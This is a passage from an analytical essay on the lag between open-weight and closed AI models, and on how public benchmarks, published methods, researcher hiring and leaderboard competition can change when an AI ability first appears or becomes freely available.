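The estimates range from about three months to about seven. Even for hacking alone, CAISI and Barry differ by two months or more, though they tested different versions of GLM on different sets of tasks. Cloutier and colleagues warn against judging every model on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. The best closed models may have reached 95% on an old test, which leaves almost no room to improve. An open-weight model that reaches 94% a few months later will seem to have caught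 up, although the closed models can by then do harder tasks.

Two other biases make the lag look shorter than it is. Training for public tests raises an open-weight model's scores more than its ability. These estimates also count from a closed model's release, though its developer had it earlier. Anthropic was using a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before it announced the model, and six weeks would add a lot to a lag of three or four months.

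The gap might also close. Mozilla estimates that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla also observes that the gap resets with every round of releases, and a projection from a short period of fast growth is not very reliable when one new closed model can overturn it.

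The lag doesn't measure how much public benchmarks help open-weight developers, because they also read published research, train on text from leading models, and benefit from cheaper computing. They might be four months behind with benchmarks and five without, or four months behind either way.

### Faster followers and the date of first arrival

What the lag does show is how much a follower would have to gain before it could change the date on which anyone first has an ability. That date belongs to whichever developer arrives first:

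Date of first arrival = the earlier of (leader's date, follower's date)

Suppose a leading lab will reach an ability in month 10 and an open-weight developer will reach it in month 14. If a new benchmark saves the open-weight developer three months and the leading lab none, the open-weight developer gets there in month 11, and the ability still first appears in month 10. If the benchmark instead saves the open-weight developer five months, that developer gets there in month 9, and the ability first appears only one month earlier.

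Project timelines are uncertain, so a follower sometimes finishes first. Suppose the four-month lag is only an average, and the difference between the two dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months. The follower then has about a 9% chance of arriving first. Saving it three months raises that chance to about 37% and brings forward the date the ability is expected to first appear by about 19 days, roughly a fifth of the time the follower saved.

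The date when anyone can download a model with the ability moves much more. In the simple version of the example, it moves by the full three months, from month 14 to month 11. People who worry about how soon an ability exists and people who worry about how soon it is freely available can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about the same benchmark's effect.

The calculation assumes that the leading labs are ahead in the ability in question. In a neglected subject, a university group may be the only one making progress. In 2012, a University of Toronto group won the ImageNet competition with a better image-recognition system than any large company had. When outsiders lead, anything that speeds them up directly brings forward the date when the ability is first achieved.

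### How outside gains reach the leading labs

Groups that trail the leading labs can still speed them up by publishing their methods. OpenAI's score of 33.2% for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified depended on Agentless, an open-source scaffold from researchers at the University of Illinois. They had developed and tested it to do well on SWE-bench, a benchmark released by other academics. OpenAI was using Agentless within two months of its release.

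But using Agentless to measure a model, as OpenAI did, is different from using it to build the next one. OpenAI may have learned something from the design, but its published results don't show that it reached any ability sooner. Followers' methods also tend to arrive late. If an open-weight developer matches a leading lab's score four months later, the lab already has a way of getting that score, and it gains only if the follower's method is cheaper or also works on something else.

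Researchers take unpublished knowledge with them when they change employers. In 2013, Google bought a small company owned by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, the researchers behind the winning ImageNet entry, and all three joined Google. Sutskever later helped to found OpenAI. Their clear win on a public test made it easy for every large company to see what they could do. Google might well have hired Hinton anyway, because he was already famous among researchers, but Krizhevsky and Sutskever had only just finished graduate school. A public result can matter far more to people at that stage than to an established scientist.

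Developers can put competitive pressure on each other without transferring any knowledge. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. Hardt, writing soon afterwards for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, described the news as David beating Goliath and noted that it shook stock markets around the world. Altman called R1 impressive and said that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward.

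That reaction came within days, too soon for lost customers to have been the main reason. Cloutier and colleagues even say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But benchmark scores were only part of the news. DeepSeek also charged very little, reported a low training cost and let anyone download the model, and investors worried about cheap competition at least as much as about rank. The scores mattered because a cheap model with poor results would not have worried them. Bringing a release forward also doesn't mean developing an ability sooner. OpenAI had already announced o3-mini, one of the models it released that week, in December.

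This pressure is strongest when followers and leaders compete at the same things, and a leaderboard may encourage that. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) is a theoretical study of how developers adjust their investments in response to a ranking based on users' preferences. It cites work by Donahue and Raghavan, who showed that ranking models by how often they win can push developers to build similar models, while giving some wins more weight can encourage them to specialise.

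For example, suppose 60 out of 100 voters like short answers and 40 like long ones. A model that gives long answers loses to one that gives short answers by 60 votes to 40. If its developer switches to short answers, it can expect to split the vote evenly. Its rank improves, but 40 voters now have no model that suits them. A small company that might have served those 40 people instead competes with the leading lab for the other 60. The theory assumes that developers respond to the ranking, so it can't show that they do. If they do, a ranking by wins would draw small developers away from the neglected abilities in which they had the best chance of being first.
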